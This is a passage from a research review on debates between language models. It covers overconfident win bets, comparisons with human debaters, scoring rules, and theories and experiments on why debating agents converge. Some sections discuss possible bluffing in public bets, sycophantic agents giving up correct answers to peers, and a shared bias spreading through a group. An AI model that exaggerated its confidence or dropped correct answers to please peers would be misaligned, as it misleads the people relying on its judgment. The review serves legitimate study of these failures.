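
People who debate also overrate their chances. Meer and Van Wesep, in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared US college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. Debaters at every level of experience were overconfident, although their predictions became more accurate as they gained experience. Prasad and Nguyen report that the debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average, and that these predictions varied much more from case to case than the models' bets did.

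The models' average of 72.9 is higher than the human figure, but their averages against copies of themselves, 64.1 and 63.5, are almost the same as it. Whether models are more overconfident than people therefore depends on which condition one compares. College debaters usually face opponents of different ability, so the debates between different models are the closer match. The wider spread of the human predictions may be a more important difference. Someone who expects to win some rounds and lose others can be overconfident on average and still predict well which rounds they will win, but a debater that bets about 73 every time doesn't distinguish likely wins from likely losses.

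Rounds of college debate don't show whether confidence grows while people argue, but *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) comes closer. It surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assigned sides at random. The debaters answered one survey after 15 minutes of preparation and another after debating for about an hour, before they learned the result. One question asked how likely it was that the proposition would win most of the other debates on the same motion, held in parallel rooms. Because the debaters did not rate their own debate, their answers reflect how strong they thought each side's case was, not their own skill.

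Preparing to argue a side was enough to shift these answers. Before anyone had spoken, proposition debaters rated the proposition's chances 5.9 percentage points higher than opposition debaters did. Sides were assigned at random, so the assignment must have caused the gap. After the debate, the gap was about 8 points. Schwardmann and colleagues do not regard this change as sizable, and they can't rule out a modest rise or fall. The debaters listed more arguments for the other side after the debate than before, so they had not simply ignored it.

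The same arithmetic gives a far larger gap for the models. When different models debated, a proposition debater and an opposition debater that each opened at 73 differed by 46 points on the proposition's chances. By the end, the average gap was about 67 points. Even the copies told that their odds were 50-50 ended 14 points apart. But the models answered a different question from the human debaters. They rated their own debate, so their bets also include any overestimate of their own skill and of the speech they had just written. The human debaters also stood to win money for accurate answers.

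Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of human debaters' overconfidence to their putting more effort into arguments for their own side and then not allowing for that imbalance. A language model told to defend a motion does much the same. When it bets on the outcome, it is judging a conversation in which it wrote one side's arguments. In that case the assigned role causes at least some of the error, and the same model might assess the debate quite well as an outsider.

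### Why models might overrate themselves

Prasad and Nguyen offer several explanations, some drawn from research on people, who tend to focus on how striking the evidence for their view is and neglect how reliable it is. They also suggest that models may not have learned what a losing position looks like, because their training text contains many more examples of tasks completed successfully than of failures. Finally, they point out that the models' average opening bet of about 73 is close to the number people often have in mind when they call something "likely". A model may simply have learned to give this number without estimating anything.

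Another of their explanations is training on human preferences. They draw on *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024), which found that preference models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. As with sycophancy, reinforcement learning can then make such statements more common, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Leng and colleagues then changed the rewards to see whether the overconfidence would shrink. In one version, they trained the preference model with explicit confidence scores so that its ratings would better reflect whether the stated confidence suited the response. In the other, they left the preference model unchanged and adjusted each reward during training according to how far it was above or below a running average of earlier rewards. Both versions reduced calibration error, and the models performed about as well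 as those trained in the standard way. Because the researchers changed the rewards directly, this is good evidence that rewards can cause overconfident statements.

Leng and colleagues' finding is weaker evidence about debates, because they studied how sure models say they are of their own responses, while Prasad and Nguyen's debaters bet on beating an opponent. More importantly, a trained preference for high numbers explains high opening bets much better than it explains rising ones. If that preference were the only cause, bets should start high and stay there. In the condition with even odds, a single sentence in the instructions lowered the average opening bet to 50, but the average still rose by seven points over the next two speeches. Running the same debates with one model before and after preference training would show how much of the high opening bets and how much of the rise the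 training causes.

The rise in confidence also requires that models give too little weight to counter-arguments. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found signs of this in debates between two models, one of them Qwen3, that discussed causal reasoning questions and reported their confidence. A model's confidence did not fall when it kept its answer after criticism from its peer, and it usually rose considerably when the peer persuaded it to change its answer.

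By the Bayesian standard, an agent that keeps its answer after a competent peer has disagreed should usually be somewhat less sure of it. An agent that checks the criticism and finds a mistake in it has no reason to lower its confidence, but that explanation would have to hold in nearly every case in which a model kept its answer, including those in which the answer was wrong. *CRAwDAD* also shows that high stated confidence does not stop a model from changing its mind. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. A model's stated confidence evidently does not always reflect how firmly it holds its answer.

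*Multi Agent Forecasting*, an undated manuscript, suggests that the effect of discussion may depend on the size of the model. On 483 yes-or-no forecasting questions, conversation with other agents made models of 7 to 14 billion parameters less overconfident and improved their scores by 28.3%. In models of 32 billion parameters or more, elaborate arguments made the overconfidence worse. The improvement was in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which settled at 0.25 after tuning. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gets exactly that score, so the smaller models may have benefited from discussion only because it pushed their forecasts towards 50%.

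### Whether a bet reveals a probability

The discussion so far assumes that a debater who bets 75 believes it has a 75% chance of winning. Whether a debater has reason to bet that way depends on what it gains or loses by betting. Prasad and Nguyen give a payoff rule in an appendix, but it can be read in two ways.

On one reading, a larger bet adds nothing to what a winner takes away, while a loser forfeits its bet. Each extra dollar can then only do harm, and the best bet is zero even for a debater that is almost certain to win. On the other reading, a win earns as much as a loss costs. If $p$ is the debater's chance of winning and $b$ is its bet, its expected gain is

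$$p\,b - (1-p)\,b = (2p-1)\,b$$

This grows with $b$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so a debater should bet all 100 dollars whether its chance of winning is 51% or 99%. The best bet is zero when $p$ is below one half, and all bets are equally good when $p$ is exactly one half. On either reading, a debater does not do best by betting its true chance of winning.

Schwardmann and colleagues used a rule without this defect. Their debaters reported a probability $r$ between 0 and 100 and could win a cash prize, with a chance of

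$$w = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is a quadratic scoring rule. If the true probability is $p$ and the report, written as a fraction, is $q$, the expected chance of the prize works out as

$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

The debater's report affects only the last term, which lowers its chance of winning the prize whenever $q$ differs from $p$. A debater with a 60% chance of winning the debate wins the prize 76% of the time if it reports 60, 72% if it reports 80, and 60% if it reports 100. The table shows how the same debater's reward differs between the rules.

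| True chance of winning | Best bet if a larger bet adds nothing to a win | Best bet if a win earns what a loss costs | Best report under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | Any amount | 50 |
| 60% | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 80% | 0 | 100 | 80 |

The defect would matter a lot if the debaters had been trying to maximize their winnings. Suppose the bets paid even money and each debater privately put its chances at 51%. Their estimates would add up to 102%, only two points too high, but both would bet 100, for a total of 200. Readers could then infer very little about the size of the error from the size of the bets. The bets would still indicate the direction of the error, because both debaters would bet only if each thought its chances were at least even.

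The debaters probably never saw the rule, however. It does not appear in the instructions that Prasad and Nguyen print for the speeches and for the separate conditions. Some idea of a payout may still have reached the debaters, since the main text describes the bets as dollar amounts and another appendix mentions a "max dividend". The opening bets in the condition with even odds suggest that the models took the number to be a percentage. These bets averaged 50.0, and debaters trying to make money would have had no particular reason to bet half their dollars. But a model can also arrive at that number by repeating the one in its instructions.

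If the debaters did not know the rule, its defect did not distort their bets, but the bets also lacked the supposed advantage of betting, which is that staking money gives a person a reason to think carefully and be honest. A model that is told to treat a number as dollars, but wins or loses nothing, is giving an ordinary confidence rating in different words, so the results are best read as stated confidence.

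A better rule might not have changed much. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros for some debaters, but this had no statistically significant effect on their confidence in their own side. The quadratic rule is also lenient. A debater that has an even chance of winning but reports 73 lowers its chance of the prize by only about five percentage points. Language models' bets also may not match the confidence they report in other ways. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) asked models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on those events at given market odds. The bets were often inconsistent with the probabilities the models had just stated.

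### Bluffing and public bets

Prasad and Nguyen answer the suspicion that debaters exaggerate on purpose by pointing out that the bets were private. They also compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning, and the two sometimes disagreed. The condition with public bets is a further check, because a debater inclined to bluff should bet more when its opponent can see the bet. At first sight, debaters did not bet more in public, since their average bets were within about a point of those in ordinary debates between copies.

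An inconsistency in the paper makes this comparison less certain. According to the main text, the even odds in the public condition were only implied by the identical opponent, but the appendix's instructions for that condition state the 50% chance outright. If the debaters saw those instructions, the public condition should be compared with the private one in which they were also told the odds were even. Public bets would then have opened 13.5 points higher than private ones and closed 17.1 points higher, as one would expect from bluffing. Prasad and Nguyen's other three conditions used private bets, so their main finding doesn't depend on which version is correct.

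A model may also bet high because it is playing a part rather than bluffing. The instructions cast it as a debater trying to win, and it may write a confident number because a confident debater would. Hiding the bets does not rule this out, since the model could play the part with nobody watching. The instruction about even odds lowered the bets but did not stop them from rising, as one might expect if the role pushed the bets up with each speech.

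### The moment of the bet

Each bet comes before the opponent's speech from the same round, so a debater can base its first bet only on its own speech. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues studied how people judge their chances in competitions. People think mostly about their own strengths and too little about their rivals', which makes them too optimistic when the task is easy and too pessimistic when it is hard. Some of this self-focus may be reasonable, because people have more reliable information about themselves than about others.

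Language models easily write fluent speeches on policy motions, so a debater that judges its chances by its own speech alone would open with a high bet. It can sensibly conclude that its speech is good, but it forgets that its opponent, especially a copy of itself, has probably written an equally good one. This account predicts that both debaters should bet below 50 on very hard tasks. Testing this would be useful because a trained preference for high numbers predicts no such reversal.

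The timing of the bets does not explain why they rise. A debater makes its first bet after reading one speech by its own side and none by the other, its second after reading two and one, and its third after reading three and two. The opponent's unseen speech is a smaller part of the debate each time. If it caused the overconfidence, the bets should fall towards 50 as the debate goes on.

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters may also have bet too high because they rated themselves in the same conversation in which they had just argued that they were right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and other models on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that overconfidence fell significantly when the models rated their confidence separately from answering.

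Changing the order of events would separate these possibilities. Each debater could bet once before reading the opponent's latest speech and once after. A fresh copy of the model, with no assigned side, could read the same transcript and estimate each side's chance of winning. If its two estimates added up to 100 while the debaters' bets added up to 150, the model would be able to assess the debate, but the role or the act of writing would be distorting its judgment. Debaters could also be asked, as Schwardmann and colleagues asked people, to estimate how their side would do in other debates on the same motion, which would leave out their own performance.

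### Uneven sides

AI judges decided the debates between different models, and the opposition won 43 of 60 (71.7%). The two sides did not have even chances before these judges, perhaps because the motions were harder to defend than to attack or because the judges were biased.

The imbalance doesn't justify the bets. Bets that accounted for it would have been about 72 for the opposition and 28 for the proposition, which still average 50. Proposition debaters instead opened at 74.6 on average, slightly higher than the opposition's 71.3. Measured against the judges' verdicts, the opposition's average bet was almost exactly right, while the proposition's was 46 points too high. The opposition's accuracy looks like luck, because both sides opened at roughly the same number and it happened to match the opposition's win rate.

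The comparison between the two sides is some of the strongest evidence that the models assessed their positions badly, because it shows that their opening bets contained almost no information about which side the judges would favor. The sum of the bets shows only that at least one debater was wrong. However, the comparison relies on the judges, and the debaters had no obvious way to foresee that the judges would prefer the opposition.

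If the opposition also had the advantage when copies debated each other, the even-odds condition misled opposition debaters by telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and they could have been right to raise their bets as the debate went on. But the proposition would then have had just as much reason to lower its bets, so the average should have stayed at 50, and it rose to 57.1.

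### Newer models

The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and there appears to be no published replication of the debaters' bets with models from 2026. The nearest recent work is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides. Opposing debaters wrote at the same time, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judges were asked how confident they were, but the paper describes no such ratings from the debaters, so its results do not show whether a newer model still raises its estimate of its chance of winning.

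Their instructions hint that newer debaters may behave differently. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position while appearing to disagree. A debater that drifts in this way concedes ground in its speeches, but it is not known whether it would also lower its private bet. They had a practical reason to prevent the drift, but a repeat of Prasad and Nguyen's experiment would be more informative if it allowed the drift and recorded the bets. If a debater conceded a point and then bet more on winning, that would be hard to explain by anything except poor self-assessment or the influence of its assigned role.

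## The view that early agreement follows from pooling similar models

Two copies of a model that share a mistaken idea will often give the same wrong answer before either has read the other's reply. When they exchange replies, each reply seems to confirm the other's mistake. This can happen even if neither copy is eager to please or bad at judging its own performance. On this view, early agreement is mainly a statistical effect. Similar agents give one another little new evidence, so debate mostly moves the group towards whatever answer was most common at the start. This could explain how a model that rarely sides with a mistaken user might still give up correct answers in a debate.

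### Debate compared with a simple vote

A group can benefit from having several answers by voting on them, without any discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit of peer debate comes from the vote alone. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

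| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate usually beat a single agent but did worse than a vote taken before the debate began. With three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 percentage points of each other.

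Newer comparisons mostly find that debate and voting perform about equally well. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models and gave both methods the same budget for generating text. Debate tied with voting or lost to it, and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Part of debate's apparent disadvantage arose because long transcripts had silently overflowed the models' context windows, and fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit into a tie. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found a slight advantage for debate on text questions. Three agents debating for two rounds beat a vote among five independent answers for four of five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

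### Why hearing peers may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results by treating an agent as a set of counts, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, one for each possible answer. The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, then draws its answer from those probabilities. Overall, it gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the counts. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to the matching count for each of them.

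Let option 1 be correct, and let $p = \alpha_1/S$ be the agent's belief in it. If the agent reads $n$ peers that each have the same chance $p$ of being right, then on average $np$ of them will be. Its expected new belief is

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{\alpha_1 + np}{S+n} = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall in any round but on average stays the same.

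For example, an agent answering a question with two options might have counts of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. It hears two peers with the same counts, so each peer is right with probability 2/3.

| Peers' answers | Chance | Agent's new counts | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | 3 to 2 | 3/5 |
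| Both wrong | 1/9 | 2 to 3 | 2/5 |

The agent's possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average exactly 2/3, the same as its starting belief. The average is also 2/3 in Choi and colleagues' version, where each agent also counts its own last answer.

A vote does better. If three such agents answer independently, all are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time. With five agents the figure is 79%. The vote is more accurate because it always picks the most popular answer, while an agent in this theory answers in proportion to its counts and so sometimes gives a less popular one. An agent that adopted the most common of the three first answers would also be right 20 times in 27, so conformity of that kind would help it.

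The theorem concerns the average agent's belief, but the vote after a debate can behave differently. When agents also count their own answers in the example, a vote after one round is right about 72% of the time, slightly less often than before the round. The agents have now learned from the same three answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

Voting also gives this gain only if 2/3 is the chance that a copy answers the question correctly each time it tries. If the copies always get the same two-thirds of the questions right and always fail on the rest, they will agree on everything and a vote will gain nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, and the closer they are to the second case, the less voting or debating can help.

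The counting theory explains early agreement poorly. Two agents in the example give the same answer 56% of the time before the debate and 59% after one round. More rounds never raise this above about 64%, because each new answer shifts the growing counts by less. Real debaters often agree completely within a round or two. The theory can explain why debate fails to raise average accuracy, but something must pull agents together more strongly than counting does.

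### When the martingale result fails

The derivation requires that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. Choi and colleagues prove that this condition holds when identical agents all read one another, and also when agents read only their own answers. The condition can fail when each agent reads only its neighbors in a line or ring, because the agents then receive different evidence. It also fails for individual agents in mixed groups, where weak agents gain on average from hearing strong ones and strong agents lose from hearing weak ones. The group's pooled belief still stays constant if everyone reads everyone and all agents have equally large counts.

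A more important assumption is that every answer adds one to the counts, regardless of whether it is correct or well reasoned. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because agents that ignore the content of arguments cannot learn from it.

In the update that Choi and colleagues describe as Bayesian, an agent uses its peers' answers to estimate how popular each answer is, whereas the Bayesian standard for weighing a disagreement treats them as evidence of which answer is true. If the agent in the example instead knew that its two peers were independent and right two-thirds of the time, and applied Bayes' rule, its belief in the correct answer would rise on average from 67% to about 73%. The martingale therefore describes one plausible way for language models to update and does not show that discussion can never help.

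Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the agents' average individual accuracy over five rounds, and found it essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was an exception, falling in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, on a test of 126 questions. The recorded rounds also appear to begin after the agents have read one another's answers. In round 1, the Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, while a single Qwen agent scored 81% and a vote on the first answers scored 99%. Five agents averaging 54% would be very unlikely to reach 99% by voting. The largest change in accuracy therefore probably came in the first exchange, before the recorded rounds.

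Some of that drop may come from how the final answers were extracted. Choi and colleagues show that a different extraction method changes a single agent's score on school math problems from 87% to 66%. But if the drop is real, this debate made the average agent worse.

### How a majority pulls in the rest

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a stronger pull. In their theory, a model that reads a question first infers the idea behind it, which they call a latent concept, and then writes an answer that fits that idea. One of their examples is a question about whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, where the concept is the scene in which a character reads the letter aloud. Peers' responses are further clues to the concept. For a question $x$, a concept $\theta$ and peers' responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the chance that an agent gives a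 new response $z$ is proportional to

$$\sum_\theta \underbrace{P(z\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}_{\text{the agent alone}} \; \underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j\mid\theta)}_{\text{pull of the other responses}}$$

Because the last term is a product, similar responses multiply one another's effect. Suppose an agent that has read only the question is 80% sure of the right idea, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then reads responses that are each twice as likely to come from the wrong idea as from the right one. One such response cuts the odds to 4 to 2, two make them even, and three leave the agent only 33% sure of the right idea. After five, it is 11% sure. This change of mind might be reasonable if the peers had reached the wrong idea independently. But if they are copies repeating one mistake, their responses count as a single piece of evidence, and the agent should still be 67% sure.

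Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, a single idea increasingly determines the agent's next answer, outweighing both the dissenting responses and the question itself. With identical agents, the chance that a round of debate changes the group's favored idea approaches zero as the group grows. They define a shared misconception as a wrong idea that several models find more plausible than the right one for most questions of some kind. The more agents share it, the lower the group's expected final accuracy. Adding models is unlikely to help if they learned the misconception from similar training data.

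This view fits early agreement better than the counting theory does, and it also doesn't assume that agents wish to please. However, two of the results concern groups that grow without bound, whereas most debates have three to ten agents. The formula also has no separate step in which an agent checks a peer's working. Under the formula, a lone dissenter can win only if its response is strong evidence for the right idea.

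### A threshold for shared bias

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, asked how strong the pull has to be before a whole group settles on a shared bias. Okawa adapted equations that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors while heat disturbs the alignment. For a choice between two options with no right answer, and leaving out the random variation found in small groups, the equation is

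$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + b}{T}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the group's average position in round $t$, from −1 if every agent picks one option to +1 if every agent picks the other. The parameter $\lambda$ is the strength of conformity, $z$ is the number of peers each agent reads, and $b$ is the agents' shared bias. Raising the temperature $T$ makes the agents' choices more random. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

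The group's behavior changes when $\lambda z/T$ passes 1. With a slight bias of $b/T = 0.05$, agents on their own would pick the favored option 52.5% of the time. In a group, about 55% of agents end up choosing it when $\lambda z/T$ is 0.5, and about 94% when it is 1.5. The change is more gradual in groups of realistic size, but lower temperatures, stronger conformity and more visible peers should all make a biased consensus more likely.

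Okawa tested 11 models from five families, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3. In one task the agents chose between the symbols O and I, and in another they chose a woman or a man for a set of duties stereotyped as male or female. They saw only one another's choices, without reasons. Okawa varied the temperature and added an artificial bias by raising the probability of one answer. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-total agreement, while higher temperatures mostly prevented this.

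Two more realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two AI-written responses was better. At a temperature of 0.1, within one or two rounds, the portfolio agents converged on American stocks and the GPT-3.5 judges converged on responses from their own model. Performance was also worse at low temperatures.

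Temperature is an ambiguous test of conformity, though, because identical agents with a slight shared preference will all pick the same option once the temperature is low enough, whether or not they see each other's answers. The conformity values Okawa estimated from the gender task were negative for the GPT models, meaning that these agents tended to move away from their peers. The equation has no threshold when conformity is negative. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still reached near-total agreement at low temperatures, so their agreement may have come mostly from being alike.

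Tests of mixed groups support the view better. Okawa estimated each model's conformity and bias from groups of identical agents, then used the estimates to predict what a group of one GPT-4.1, one Llama and one DeepSeek agent would do. The predictions closely matched the results. As the artificial bias varied, the mixed group's final position ranged only from −0.5 to 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for identical agents.

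The threshold theory does not directly contradict the agreeableness view, because $\lambda$ measures how much agents follow their peers, not why. Okawa names sycophancy as one of the causes. Under the theory, a group can also reach a lopsided consensus when each agent has only a modest tendency to conform, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that individual agents are unusually deferential.

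### What failed debates look like

If pooling is the main problem, most failed debates should involve agents that shared an error, whereas if agreeableness is the main problem, many should involve a correct agent that gave way. Li and colleagues examined 100 failures from M3MAD-Bench by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's errors. In 17, a correct answer came up but the final step that combined the answers missed it. The other 18 include debates in which correct agents conformed to a wrong consensus and debates that deteriorated through repetition or changes of format. Correct agents giving way were therefore the main cause of at most 18 failures, compared with 65 for shared errors.

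With a sample of 100, the margin of error around the 65% is about nine points, which is too small to change the comparison. The labels are a bigger problem, because agents that all began with the same wrong answer and kept it may not have influenced one another. The question may simply have been too hard for the model.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) avoids such judgments by comparing only the majority answer before and after debates among copies of one model. The majority started out right on 152 of 200 questions, and debate made it wrong on six of those. Debate also corrected five of the 48 answers that started out wrong, so gains and losses nearly balanced, which is roughly what the martingale result would predict. Of the 49 wrong answers at the end, 43 had been wrong from the beginning.

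Yao and colleagues' debates fit the same pattern. When two Qwen agents debated MMLU-Pro questions, about a third of the final answers were wrong, but one agent's correct answer failed to prevail in only about 10% of debates. Most errors in ordinary peer debate therefore seem to come from questions on which the agents had little correct knowledge to share. This makes agreeableness a smaller part of the overall error rate. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why agents lose a correct answer when one of them has it, and high sycophancy scores could still indicate the cause in those cases.

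### Whether correct answers carry more weight

Those who think agents respond to the quality of arguments can reject the assumption that every answer counts the same. In the worked example, if a correct peer adds 2 to the agent's counts and a wrong peer adds 1, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from 67% to 72% in one round. If wrong peers are more persuasive, adding 2 while correct peers add 1, it falls to 61%.

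Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found some evidence for the favorable case in debates among five GPT-4o agents. When a correct peer was available, wrong agents adopted its answer more often than correct agents adopted a wrong one. The gap was eight to nine percentage points after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer. But it was about the same size when agents saw only their peers' answers, without reasons, so better arguments cannot explain it. Correct agents may have held their answers more firmly.

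Hao and colleagues also built groups of four peers with a known number of correct answers. An agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer helped somewhat against three wrong ones, but the number of correct peers had a much larger effect, as Estornell and Liu's theory implies.

The advantage of correct answers did not make the group's vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35% of 4,900 questions both after the agents had read one another's full reasoning and after they had reconsidered alone. Debate corrected 107 wrong majorities but also turned 107 right ones wrong. One reason is a shortage of correct peers, since even agents that are good at recognizing a correct answer can't adopt one that nobody offers. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had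 no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority.

Several papers from 2026 try to avoid the martingale result by giving correct answers an advantage. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's own assessment of the debate, called a "private critique", to the counts and trains models so that this assessment favors the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident peers. If confidence rises with correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer increases from round to round. In that theory, making the agents' first answers more diverse improves the starting odds but doesn't make the debate itself favor the correct answer.

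These proofs show that debate helps if agents have a signal that points towards the truth, but it is unclear whether they do. Weighting by confidence would have done little for Du and colleagues' agents, which were highly confident even when they disagreed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) relies on a different asymmetry, in which one agent leads and the others only criticize its reasoning. This removes the equal influence that the martingale result requires, but it can also spread the leader's mistakes. Any gain again depends on the criticism being right more often than it is misleading.

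Another objection is that the theorem covers only questions with a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no answers to count and its quality varies continuously, so the theorem doesn't rule out improvement. But it doesn't guarantee improvement either, and when Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, the best agent's score for overlap with a reference summary barely changed between rounds.

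## Whether peers cause the change of answer

An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's may be deferring to the peer, or it may have learned from the peer's argument. It may also be unstable, and would have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway. These three cases look alike in a transcript. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a self-reflection control, in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer's response. A condition in which the agent sees its peers' answers but not their reasons also helps.

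The share of answers that change in the control estimates how unstable the agent's answers are. If more change when the agent sees its peers' answers without reasons, those answers caused the increase, and any further increase when it also sees the reasons comes from the arguments. These comparisons are better at separating the causes of change than at showing whether the agent behaved well. An agent may be sensible to follow an answer given without reasons, since that answer is evidence if the peer is reliable, and it may also be persuaded by a bad argument.

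### Debates without the control

Wynn and colleagues found that all ten of their three-agent groups did worse after debating CommonsenseQA. They also ran the same groups on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers. For each test, they drew 100 questions, let the agents debate for two rounds, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the vote before and after debate.

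| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
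| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups on GSM8K and in three on MMLU. Most standard errors are around two points, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed on any test for the group of three GPT-4o-mini copies, and the largest loss on each test came in a group without that model.

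To find out why correct answers disappeared, Wynn and colleagues first counted how often agents kept or changed their answers. Most agents that were wrong stayed wrong, and more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some agents kept a correct answer in the first round but gave it up in the second, which they attribute to social pressure.

An excess of harmful switches means that accuracy is falling, but it does not mean that wrong arguments persuade better than right ones, because a group that is mostly right has more correct answers to lose. If 80 of 100 agents are right and every agent has a 10% chance of switching between right and wrong, the expected result is eight harmful switches and two beneficial ones. Wrong agents would have to switch four times as readily as right ones for accuracy to stay the same.

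Correct agents gave up their answer most often when no other agent agreed with them, and less often the more peers shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but the Bayesian standard also recommends it. Question difficulty could also explain it, because an agent is most likely to be alone with a correct answer on a hard question, where it is unsure and might have dropped the answer even without peers.

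In their third test, aimed at sycophancy, they told the agents that each correct answer earned a payoff of one, each wrong answer earned nothing, and the goal was to maximize the total. Harmful switches did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose. Wynn and colleagues conclude only that this remedy is not enough on its own, which is fair, since a trained habit of agreeing could survive an instruction. Still, the result is easier to explain if the agents were mistaken or unstable, because a reminder to be right does not help an agent that believes a wrong argument.

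None of these tests can show how often the agents would have changed their answers without peers. The table compares debate with a vote on the first answers, and no group got a second attempt without peers. The extra attempt may therefore account for some of the gains on GSM8K and some of the losses elsewhere.

### Teams of small models revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) added the missing control by comparing debate with self-correction. Each team consisted of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it received the same revision prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing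 from its peers. In a third condition, it received reasoning that agents had written about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone disturbs a model.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large and unusual numbers, and from "MMLU-Hard", the paper's own selection of five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

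| Test and model | One agent | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Debate | Agreement, self-correction | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
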